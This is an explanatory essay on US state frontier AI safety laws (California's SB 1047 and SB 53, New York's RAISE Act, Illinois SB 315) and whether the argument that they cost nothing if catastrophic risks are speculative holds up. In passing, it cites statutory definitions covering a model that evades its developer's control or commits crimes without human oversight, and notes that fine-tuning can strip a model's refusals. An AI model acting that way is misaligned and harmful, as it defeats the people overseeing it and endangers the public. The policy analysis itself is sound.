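# The argument that AI safety bills cost nothing if catastrophic risks are speculative

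## The bills and the charge that they regulate science fiction

Frontier AI safety bills are state measures that require developers of the most powerful AI systems to guard against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. California's legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws. Opponents of SB 1047 often called the catastrophes it addressed hypothetical, and some called them science fiction. Supporters replied that a law tied to catastrophic harm or to very large models costs nothing if the risks are not real. Whether this reply, the no-burden argument, works depends a good deal on what each law requires and what the critics were claiming.

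### Frontier models, and why the laws count computation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT. It is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means running enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Each addition or multiplication during training counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. All four laws use the same threshold to identify the models they cover, which is more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

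AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the final text of SB 1047. Under the bill's definition, a "computing cluster" had to have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so several weeks is more realistic.

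Legislators care about what a model can do, and computation is a stand-in for that. It is a decent one because developers have mostly made models more capable by making them larger and training them on more data, both of which take more operations. It is also practical because a developer can estimate the computation from the hardware it has booked and how long it plans to run it, before there is a model whose abilities anyone could measure. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs California's Department of Technology to weigh, in its yearly review of the law's definitions, whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

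Still, the number of training operations is only a rough guide to a model's ability, since a better training method can produce the same ability with fewer operations. An early version of SB 1047 tried to allow for this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an official analysis of the March 2024 text, the bill also covered any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one over the operations threshold. The final text replaced the benchmark test with a cost test.

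Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model's weights by training it on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, while someone with bad intentions might fine-tune one until it stops refusing requests for dangerous instructions. How easily an outsider can do either depends on who holds the weights. Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

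### From SB 1047 to the Illinois act

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its central term was "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same toll from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
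- other harms of comparable gravity

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Developers had to take reasonable care against critical harm and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents. Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support after Wiener adopted some of the company's amendments. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, backed it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions between May and late August 2024, so a criticism from that summer may concern wording that was later changed or removed.

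A year after the veto, Newsom signed a gentler successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" where SB 1047 used "critical harm." The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a plan for managing these risks.

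New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a stricter form than the final law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) reports that the original barred developers from deploying models in New York that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury, and that Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the text closer to California's SB 53. She signed the act on December 19, 2025 and the amendment that rewrote it on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Much of the remaining text matches SB 53 word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

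Illinois came third, with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. It is the first of these laws, in force or forthcoming, to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The politics had also changed since SB 1047, which got through the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee along party lines. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

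| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computation to train; also very large fine-tunes of such models | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million | As SB 53, for models in New York; academic research at the state's universities exempt | As SB 53 |
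| **Which harms** | Critical harm: mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| **Main duties** | Reasonable care; safety protocol; shutdown capability; testing before release; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit; incident reports within 72 hours | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure filing and a share of the regulator's costs; no new whistleblower rules | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure filing and fee, and a yearly independent audit |
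| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or imminent danger; damages on top | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Status** | Dead since the veto of September 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

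The three enacted laws follow what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". SB 1047 is the outlier. It covered a model trained from scratch only if the computation cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first harmful violation was at least $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. The larger difference is that SB 1047 held developers to a standard of care that a court would judge, while under the later laws a developer mostly chooses its own methods, publishes them and has to keep to them.

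Federal law could still displace these state laws. In February 2026 Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that two attempts in Congress to bar state AI regulation had failed in 2025, and that a White House executive order that December had promised federal rules and draft legislation. A leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome state law, but the published order left it out. Phillips-Robins and Singer thought an act of Congress was the most likely way for any part of the RAISE Act to be overturned, and doubted that the administration could do much without one. In July 2026 Levi and colleagues still described the Illinois act as adding to a patchwork of state laws.

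### "Science fiction" and "hypothetical"

The science-fiction charge emerged in the summer of 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly. Shortly before the floor vote that August, *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, reported that prominent figures in the industry, including many who had earlier raised safety concerns, were dismissing worries about AI as science fiction. The article does not attribute the phrase to anyone by name.

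*California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley: "It almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this." On a close reading, the bill itself struck him as unreal. He then asked for a narrower one aimed at specific near-term harms, which is a complaint about priorities and leaves open whether the catastrophes could happen.

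Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill was "regulating hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications", and asked whether startups should be paying lawyers and auditors to guard against such risks. Representative Zoe Lofgren similarly contrasted hypothetical risks with demonstrable ones. Reason itself was harsher, tying the bill to a movement driven by a "doomsday prediction" of human extinction and arguing that lawmakers had not realized how much such narratives differed from the views of the wider AI community.

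The charge that the bills regulate science fiction contains two claims: that the harms are impossible, and that evidence for them is lacking. The first is a strong prediction that no model will ever give real help with a nerve agent, however well testers probe it. A critic who makes only the second claim may put the chance at one in ten, or decline to estimate it, and still object to legislating on a guess. The no-burden argument responds to the claim of impossibility, so this critic could accept it and still oppose the bill.

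Neither Reason nor KQED quotes an opponent who says outright that the harms are impossible, though two articles are a small sample and some critics may well have been blunter elsewhere. Ng called the harms "hypothetical", and Kohler quotes Lofgren using the same word. It fits the claim that the harms lack evidence at least as well as the claim that they are impossible.

It is also hard to maintain that all the listed critical harms are impossible. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible. He pointed to hackers and foreign states that might use a model to take down infrastructure or design a biological weapon. The bill's definition of critical harm supports his point, because a model only had to materially enable the harm, so an attack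 by a person using a capable model could have qualified.

The complaint about evidence is the more serious of the two, and supporters could have answered it better. Senator Scott Wiener read Newsom's veto message as suggesting that the bill lacked an empirical basis. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any such implication "patently absurd", arguing that leading AI minds had crafted the bill. His reply cites the drafters' expertise but no data. Anthropic came closer to providing evidence. Kohler reports that the company said its work with biodefense and cyber experts showed a trend towards the potential for serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. Although this was only a forecast, it deserves some weight because the company has direct access to frontier models.

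The legislatures claimed only that catastrophic harm from AI was possible. California's legislature wrote in SB 1047 that future AI "may also have the potential" to create novel threats if humans did not properly control it. In SB 53 it recorded a "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and New York State Senate text repeats the sentence almost unchanged. Critics who think the harms are impossible have to reject these findings, but critics who think the evidence is thin can accept them and dispute only whether a possibility is reason enough to legislate.

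## The argument and its three forms

The no-burden argument starts from the skeptic's premise that the catastrophes are science fiction, and concludes that the law would then have nothing to act on. Nathan Calvin, who helped draft SB 1047, came closest to stating the whole argument in an August 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on The 80,000 Hours Podcast. He said he liked liability as an approach because "if the risks do not manifest, then the companies aren't liable." By his account, a company is "good" if it tests for the risks, finds nothing, releases its model and sees no harm follow.

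Supporters have argued for this conclusion in three ways. They may say that the law's duties apply only once someone finds a danger or a harm occurs (the trigger form), that the law covers only a few very large developers (the scope form), or that opponents who call the harms impossible cannot also fear being liable for them (the consistency form). People switch between these forms in debate, but each has different premises and would prove something different.

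### The trigger form

1. The law costs a developer something only if tests find a dangerous capability in its model or the model contributes to a catastrophic harm.
2. If AI catastrophes are impossible, tests will find no dangerous capability and no such harm will occur.
3. So if AI catastrophes are impossible, the law costs developers nothing.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, used this form in the comments under his blog post *In Support of SB 1047*. A commenter called chatgpt4president had insisted that language models cannot be dangerous because all they can do is put pixels on a screen. Aaronson replied that anyone who finds it ridiculous to imagine current AI causing serious harm "should for that very reason have no objection to a liability regime", since it has real consequences only if serious harm occurs.

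The argument is an apt reply here because the person it addresses says outright that the harms are impossible. But it doesn't answer another commenter, Ilay, to whom Aaronson made the same reply. Ilay had granted that AI might be risky and wanted lawmakers to wait until they knew more about the harms it actually causes.

A reader named Neil then disputed premise 1. He pointed out that SB 1047 made developers file safety plans in advance as well as making them liable after the fact. In one of the four outcomes he sketched, the technology is not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and the bill will have imposed "a deadweight cost with no benefit."

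Calvin's statement has the same gap. The company he describes is in the clear once its tests find nothing, but someone still has to pay for the tests. Rodriguez told him it felt "kind of dismissive" to say the bill has no costs if the risks aren't real, and mentioned both money and incentives. Calvin replied that testing and compliance cost little compared with training the models, rather than insisting that they cost nothing. He likened the spending to home insurance, which people buy without being certain that their house will burn down. That is a good reason to support the bill for someone who sees a few percent chance of disaster, the figure Calvin used, but someone who puts the chance at zero has reason to oppose it, because the money would insure against something that cannot happen.

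Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed the duties in an early version of the bill in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. Developers had to protect their models from theft by capable attackers such as foreign states, be able to shut down the copies they held, and test for dangerous abilities. If the tests found any, the developer had to show that its safeguards would work. Only this last duty depends on the test results. The early version also included a limited duty exemption, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024), described as removing most of the burden for models that developers could show to be safe. This exemption made the early version closer to premise 1 than the final text was.

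Premise 2 is less likely to be false, but it can be. Testers cannot stage a catastrophe, so they measure abilities that might lead to one, such as answering questions about growing viruses. A model could do well on those questions even if some practical obstacle meant that nobody could ever turn its answers into a weapon. The developer would then still have to put safeguards in place, even though the catastrophe was impossible.

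Legislators mostly stated only parts of this argument. Senator Wiener told Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at Vox, that developers would have to do the safety testing they already claimed to be doing or planning, and that if the testing revealed a significant risk of catastrophe, they would have to try to reduce it. This is most of premise 1, but he did not say that the bill would cost nothing if the tests found nothing.

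Wiener described the same sequence to Representative Lofgren in an August 2024 letter, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He answered the charge of science fiction by saying that the bill was about "very tangible risks", and he cited a biologist, press reports on national security experts and the AI companies' own documents. This defense differs from the no-burden argument, which is supposed to persuade even a reader who thinks all of that evidence is worthless.

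Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, made a similar argument. In *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said a company should not release a model if its own testing shows a massive risk. When asked why the burden would not be too great, he said companies had already largely committed to these steps. His op-ed, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, presents the dangers as concrete, with examples such as students without science backgrounds who used chatbots to identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Bores thus argued that the law would add little burden and that the risks are real, but he did not claim that the law would cost nothing if the risks were speculative. His remark about release applies only to the original RAISE Act, because the amended law has no such ban.

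Premise 1 would have been closest to the truth under the "deterrence model" that Anthropic proposed in the summer of 2024. Developers would write safety plans as they saw fit, and would share liability if their model caused a catastrophe and a substandard plan had materially contributed to it. Garrison Lovely reported in The Nation (2024) that Wiener's team liked most of Anthropic's suggestions, but that Wiener was reluctant to move fully away from enforcement before harm. His reluctance makes sense for someone who believes in the risks, because a fine after a pandemic comes too late. But enforcement before harm means that a developer could face enforcement when no catastrophe was ever going to happen. Even the final text kept duties that applied before any harm.

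### The scope form

1. The law places duties only on developers whose models exceed a very high threshold of computation or cost.
2. Those developers are so few and so rich that the duties take up a negligible share of what they spend.
3. So the law costs everyone else nothing, and costs those developers next to nothing.

Senator Scott Wiener relied on this form from the beginning. In the press release introducing SB 1047, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office promised that the duties "do not apply to startups developing less potent models." He made the same point about startups and smaller companies in his letter to Lofgren. Mowshowitz told developers below the threshold, "You do not need to do anything at all." The California State Assembly's privacy committee denied in an analysis that the bill would create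 "exorbitant costs for startups." On The Cognitive Revolution, Bores guessed that the RAISE Act would cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more.

While interviewing Calvin, Rodriguez argued that any company rich enough to train such a model can also afford to test it, and that other companies don't have to. This is a very strong reply to the fear that SB 1047 would crush small startups directly. Seth Finkelstein, another commenter on Aaronson's post, objected that a large company could drain a smaller rival's resources by forcing it to prove in court that the law did not cover it. That might matter to a company near the law's threshold, but few small companies come anywhere near spending $100 million on one training run.

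If the scope form works, it works equally well whether the risks are speculative or real, because the number and wealth of the developers do not depend on whether AI can help someone make a nerve agent. Its conclusion is also weaker than the trigger form's, since a duty that a rich company can easily afford is still a cost to that company. A skeptic may fairly ask why anyone should pay even a small amount to prevent something impossible.

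It is uncertain how small the amount would have been. Calvin told Rodriguez that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of training costs, an estimate he based on talks with people who knew what the measures required. Alexander guessed that safety testing would add less than 1 percent. For a model that cost $100 million to train, Calvin's range is $1 million to about $9 million, and Alexander's guess is less than $1 million. Neither broke his figure down, and their estimates may not cover the same tasks. Alexander offered to bet that if the bill passed, companies would not report spending a large percentage of their budgets on compliance, far beyond what they already spent, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction could not be tested.

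### The consistency form

1. Some opponents say that the catastrophes the law addresses are impossible.
2. The same opponents object that the law would make developers liable for those catastrophes.
3. Nobody can be liable for a catastrophe that cannot happen.
4. So these opponents must give up either the claim or the objection.

Wiener made this charge himself, telling Piper, "We definitely hear contradictions." He said some opponents claimed "this is all science fiction" and called anyone focused on safety part of a cult, and then said, "We can't possibly be liable if these catastrophes happen."

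This form of the argument reaches a conclusion about the bill's opponents. Even if Wiener was right that they contradicted themselves, this did not show that the bill cost nothing, because a contradiction does not settle which of the two statements is false. An opponent could stop calling the risks science fiction and still object to liability. The dispute would then be about who should pay for a real danger, which the no-burden argument does not address.

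The charge also requires a single person who holds both views, because a researcher who calls the risks imaginary and an investor who worries about lawsuits merely disagree with each other. Wiener named no such person. Calvin told Rodriguez that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, had called many of the risks the bill addresses science fiction. Calvin also described unnamed defenders of open-source AI who say they know for a fact that extreme risks will never arise. These descriptions come from an adversary, but they suggest that some opponents went further than the ones KQED and Reason quoted.

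Several prominent critics avoid the contradiction because they never claimed that catastrophe was impossible. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, from a newsletter hostile to SB 1047, quotes Lofgren as saying that "there is little evidentiary basis for the bill" and that it would impose liability for what other people do with a model. Even if the evidence is thin, harm could still occur, and developers could still have to pay for it. Andrew Ng called the risks hypothetical and also argued, according to KQED, that the mere threat of legal action would discourage large companies from sharing open-source software. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the policy researcher Dean Ball objected to making developers liable for major crimes that other people commit with their models. This objection about fairness makes sense only if such crimes can happen.

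Even someone who thinks the catastrophes are impossible can consistently fear the law, because premise 3 treats being liable under a correct reading of the facts and being found liable by a court as the same thing. Criminals can attack a power grid without any help from AI. Suppose they do $500 million in damage and investigators find that they used a chatbot for some routine programming. The skeptic can believe that the chatbot made no real difference and still worry, perhaps too much, that a court will find that it "materially enabled" the attack.

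Other fears came from misreading the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes a letter from startups claiming that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener called this "categorically false." Calvin explained to Rodriguez that the bill had once required some statements under penalty of perjury, that perjury means lying intentionally, and that amendments had since removed the requirement. On this account, the startups were wrong about the text, but that doesn't make them inconsistent.

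A skeptic may also object to the precedent. Calvin thought many opponents cared less about the details of SB 1047 than about stopping a first step toward shutting down AI development. Aaronson said the only version of the opposition that made sense to him was that the bill was a stalking horse, a mild measure that would give people worried about catastrophe a say in policy and lead to harsher measures. Both rejected this reasoning. But the objection is consistent with thinking the harms are imaginary, since someone who thinks so has good reason not to want legislatures to get used to regulating them. Showing that this particular bill would cost little does not answer that objection.

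### What a law costs a developer

A simple formula brings the different claims about cost together:

developer's cost = F + tM + hL

A developer's expected cost is F + tM + hL. F is the cost of the fixed duties, which apply regardless of test results, such as writing a safety plan, running the tests and paying an auditor. The chance that the tests trigger a duty to mitigate is t, and M is the cost of mitigation, including any sales lost to a delayed release. The chance that a court holds the developer liable is h, and L is the amount it then owes.

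If the risk of catastrophe is zero, the no-burden argument holds only if t and h are also zero and F is negligible. The trigger form implies that t and h are zero if tests and courts make no mistakes, but it doesn't address F. The scope form is mainly a claim that F is small for developers the law covers, plus the observation that the whole sum is zero for all others. The consistency form concerns only h.

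As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer spends $1 million on fixed duties in a world where AI cannot cause a catastrophe. There is a 1 in 50 chance that its tests wrongly flag the model, requiring $10 million in extra safeguards, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a court wrongly holds the developer responsible for a $500 million attack. The expected cost is $1 million plus $200,000 plus $500,000, or $1.7 million. Better tests and careful courts would bring this down towards $1 million, but getting it to zero would require removing the fixed duties.

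Under SB 53, which is already law, a developer can owe a fine simply for failing to publish a required document. So h can exceed zero even if no catastrophe occurs and no court makes a mistake, although a developer that completes the required paperwork can keep it close to zero.

Supporters would say, rightly, that each term should include only what the law adds. Wiener told Piper that developers already faced much broader liability under ordinary negligence law, where anyone harmed can sue, than under SB 1047, where only the attorney general could. If he is right, the law might increase h only slightly. And if a company would have tested its model anyway, the tests should not count as a cost of the law.

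Supporters can take this argument only so far. In his op-ed, Bores imagines a company that spends six months on safety testing and loses market share to a rival that spends three, after which the first company also cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. If the law stops this race, as he wants, some company will test for longer than it would have chosen to, and the sales it loses in those months are a cost of the law. That cost is well worth it if the tests catch something terrible, but wasted if there is nothing to catch. A supporter can say that companies already do everything the law requires, or that the law is needed to stop them from cutting corners, but the more often the law is needed, the less the first claim helps to show that F is negligible.

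The formula leaves out costs to people other than the developer, such as a startup that loses access to a free model because a large company decides not to release it. Calvin acknowledged to Rodriguez that this issue was more complex than direct costs to startups, and that people raised it in good faith.

Even if the no-burden argument succeeded completely, it would give a convinced skeptic no reason to support the law. If catastrophe is impossible, the law prevents nothing, so the skeptic will be indifferent at best, and any cost is a reason to oppose it. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who backed SB 1047, conceded in The Nation (2024) that for someone certain the risks could never be realized, "there's no reason for this bill." He then disputed the skeptics' right to be certain, asking when the members of Congress who opposed the bill had become experts in AI. That is a better strategy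 than telling skeptics that their certainty makes the bill free.

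## Duties that apply only if a danger is found

A triggered duty is a legal obligation that arises only if a developer finds a dangerous capability in its model or if a harm occurs. None of the four bills relied on such duties alone. SB 1047 came closest. Until June 2024, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that its model was harmless.

### If-then commitments

AI companies were already using the same conditional approach in their own safety policies. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023 and urged companies to adopt it, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place". The developer promises to delay release, or even further development, until the mitigations are in place.

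Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He calls this ability a tripwire capability. Under his sample commitment, a developer could release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store its weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

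People who disagree about the risk could accept this rule for different reasons. Someone who thinks the capability is a year away expects serious protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect the commitment to "amount to little beyond running evaluations", as Karnofsky puts it. His claim is more careful than the trigger form of the no-burden argument because it includes the burden of testing, which remains even if the skeptic is right.

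The skeptic's remaining burden depends on how good the tests are. In Karnofsky's account, the ideal experiment would give people without relevant expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, and measure whether they produced and released a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead have volunteers work with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen, but this is slow and expensive, so in 2024 most testers relied on question-and-answer tests.

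Answering questions is easier than building a weapon, so these tests can show that a weak model is safe, but they can't clear a stronger model even if it is harmless. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, meaning that developers start the mitigations when tests suggest the tripwire is near. This is sensible if the danger is real, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but it makes a developer more likely to pay for unnecessary mitigations if the danger is imaginary.

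### How the limited duty exemption worked

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made some duties conditional through a limited duty exemption. A developer could claim the exemption if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, meaning one that could be used to enable a critical harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model.

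To leave a margin, the developer also had to rule out that the model might "come close" to such a capability, and to allow for changes others might make after training, such as fine-tuning it, connecting it to other software or removing its safeguards. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

There were two points at which a developer could make the determination:

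- **Before training**, by comparison. The new model qualified if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than some other model, and would have no greater general capability. The other model had to be either exempt itself or too small to be covered and manifestly lacking in hazardous capabilities.
- **After training**, by testing. The developer ran the tests in its own safety protocol and claimed the exemption if the results ruled out a hazardous capability with the required margin.

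In either case, the developer had to file a certification under penalty of perjury with the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office. The certification had to give the basis for the determination and, after training, the test methods and results.

Most of the bill's requirements then no longer applied. An exempt developer did not have to maintain a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, put safeguards in place before release or certify its compliance every year. The April text still required it to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours and, if it sold access to the model, to publish a uniform price schedule. The new office could also charge a fee for the certification.

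If a developer claimed the exemption before training and the finished model turned out stronger than expected, the developer had 30 days from the end of training to report the error. It also had to stop operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. A good-faith error handled this way did not count as a violation.

A developer that made an unreasonable determination would still have owed every duty it had skipped, and a court could have fined it for skipping them. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. "Foreseeable" meant that a government body, a testing organization it cited, or another developer of a comparable model had identified the problem by the time of release. The text did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so on a literal reading a company could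 have been at fault for missing a problem that only a competitor knew about.

### One harmless model under two versions of the bill

Suppose a company plans to spend $120 million on computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold, and the model will be harmless.

Under the April text, a company's burden depends heavily on whether a stronger model already has an exemption. If one does, the company can file its certification before training, check the finished model's scores and release it. Its burden is then some paperwork, a fee and the few duties that still apply, so the no-burden argument is nearly right in this case.

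If the company is at the frontier, it has no stronger exempt model to point to. Before training, it has to secure the weights against sophisticated attackers, build a shutdown capability, follow official guidance and write a testing protocol detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. After training, it has to run those tests, which must allow for expert fine-tuning. It can claim the exemption only if the tests reveal no danger. It can then drop the remaining duties, including the yearly reviews and certifications and any safeguards before release, but it has already paid for the preparation and testing.

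The August 2024 text requires much the same preparation. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an entry in a legislation tracker, lists the shutdown capability and the written protocol among the things a developer needed before training. But test results showing that a model is harmless no longer release its developer from any duties. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of its protocol and undergo an outside audit every year, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary sympathetic to SB 1047.

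Removing the exemption made the most difference to companies behind the frontier. A company training a weaker copy of a model already on the market could previously have filed one form, but now it had to do roughly what the leading company did. One duty in the August text still depended on danger, because the company only had to take reasonable care, and a harmless model calls for few safeguards. The cost of mitigation might therefore have stayed low even without an exemption, provided the company could persuade a court, if challenged, that the model was harmless.

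### Whether anyone can certify that a model is safe

The critics' main objection, that the exemption was impossible to obtain, misdescribed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it without first establishing that it was safe. The April text provided that a developer "may" claim the exemption before training, and one that did not could still train the model if it met the ordinary duties. Even the March text, which made developers consider the exemption before training, allowed those who could not vouch for their model to go ahead with safeguards, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains.

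A better version of the objection is that nobody can certify that a model will never cause a catastrophe. Brookings reports that critics described the bill as requiring developers to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would do so, and that a group of Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible". Brookings replied that the bill required only "reasonable assurance" by the time of the Caltech letter. The California Legislature had written that standard into the June 5 text and specified that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

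That is a good answer to the letter, but the April wording was harder to satisfy. Its standard, to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model might come close to a dangerous ability, sounds demanding even with the word "reasonably" in it. The April text also set no limit on how much further training counted as a modification of the original model, so a developer could have been asked to vouch for a model that someone else had trained for twice as long. The June text partly addressed this by treating a model as new if fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the original computation.

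The tests were still immature after the wording improved. Karnofsky, who supports rules of this kind, called the field of dangerous-capability evaluations "a very young one". He warned that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when someone prompts it differently, fine-tunes it or gives it better tools. A model can also look more capable than it is if it has memorized similar problems from its training data. Brookings also conceded that frontier models' capabilities are hard to bring out fully and that the best methods were still developing.

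The bill therefore did not demand certainty, contrary to what its critics said, though they were right that an honest developer at the frontier might have been unable to get a harmless model exempted. The exemption depended on what the developer could show, which matters for the no-burden argument because a harmless model that was hard to test would have carried the same duties as a dangerous one.

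### The dispute over perjury

The penalty of perjury made the uncertainty sound more frightening. Brookings quotes one critic who went further than the startups' letter and wrote of throwing developers in jail "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

Calvin replied that perjury means lying intentionally. This matches Brookings' explanation of California law, which requires that a person willfully state that something is true while knowing it is false. An engineer who ran sensible tests, found nothing and certified that would not have committed a crime even if the model later helped someone build a weapon.

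This reply settles what the law was, but not whether the clause had any effect. Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win even less often, but some observers warned that an ambitious prosecutor might try. Even after a lawyer explained all this, a cautious executive might decline to sign a statement about an uncertain test. If the model was harmless, that caution would be a burden created by the law even though there was no catastrophic risk.

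But fear of perjury was a poor reason to avoid the exemption, because a developer without one had to sign more statements under penalty of perjury. Under the April text, it had to certify its compliance every year in a filing signed under that penalty by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The filing had to describe any hazardous capabilities the model had or might reasonably have.

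### Who removed the exemption

Legislators removed the exemption first. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, proposed amendments to abolish it, and LegiScan lists an amended text dated June 20. The perjury clause lasted about two months longer. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* records a favorable report from the Appropriations Committee on August 15. The amendments announced with that report replaced perjury with civil penalties and appeared in the August 19 text. Brookings doubted that the change would matter much because perjury convictions are rare.

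Mowshowitz has blamed the bill's opponents for the loss of the exemption, arguing that they killed a provision that only narrowed the bill. He is right about what the provision did, at least from April onward. Developers did not have to claim the exemption, and one that ignored it had the same duties as if the provision had never existed. The March version fits his description less well because it required every covered developer to consider whether it could make the determination.

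It is less clear whether the opponents caused the exemption's removal. The committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 at length and accepted that developers were in "an impossible position". But in the quoted passage, the Chamber was complaining that developers could not qualify for the exemption, which is a reason to make qualifying easier. The committee also had its own reason, because it read the bill as assuming that models above the threshold are inherently risky and thought it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset".

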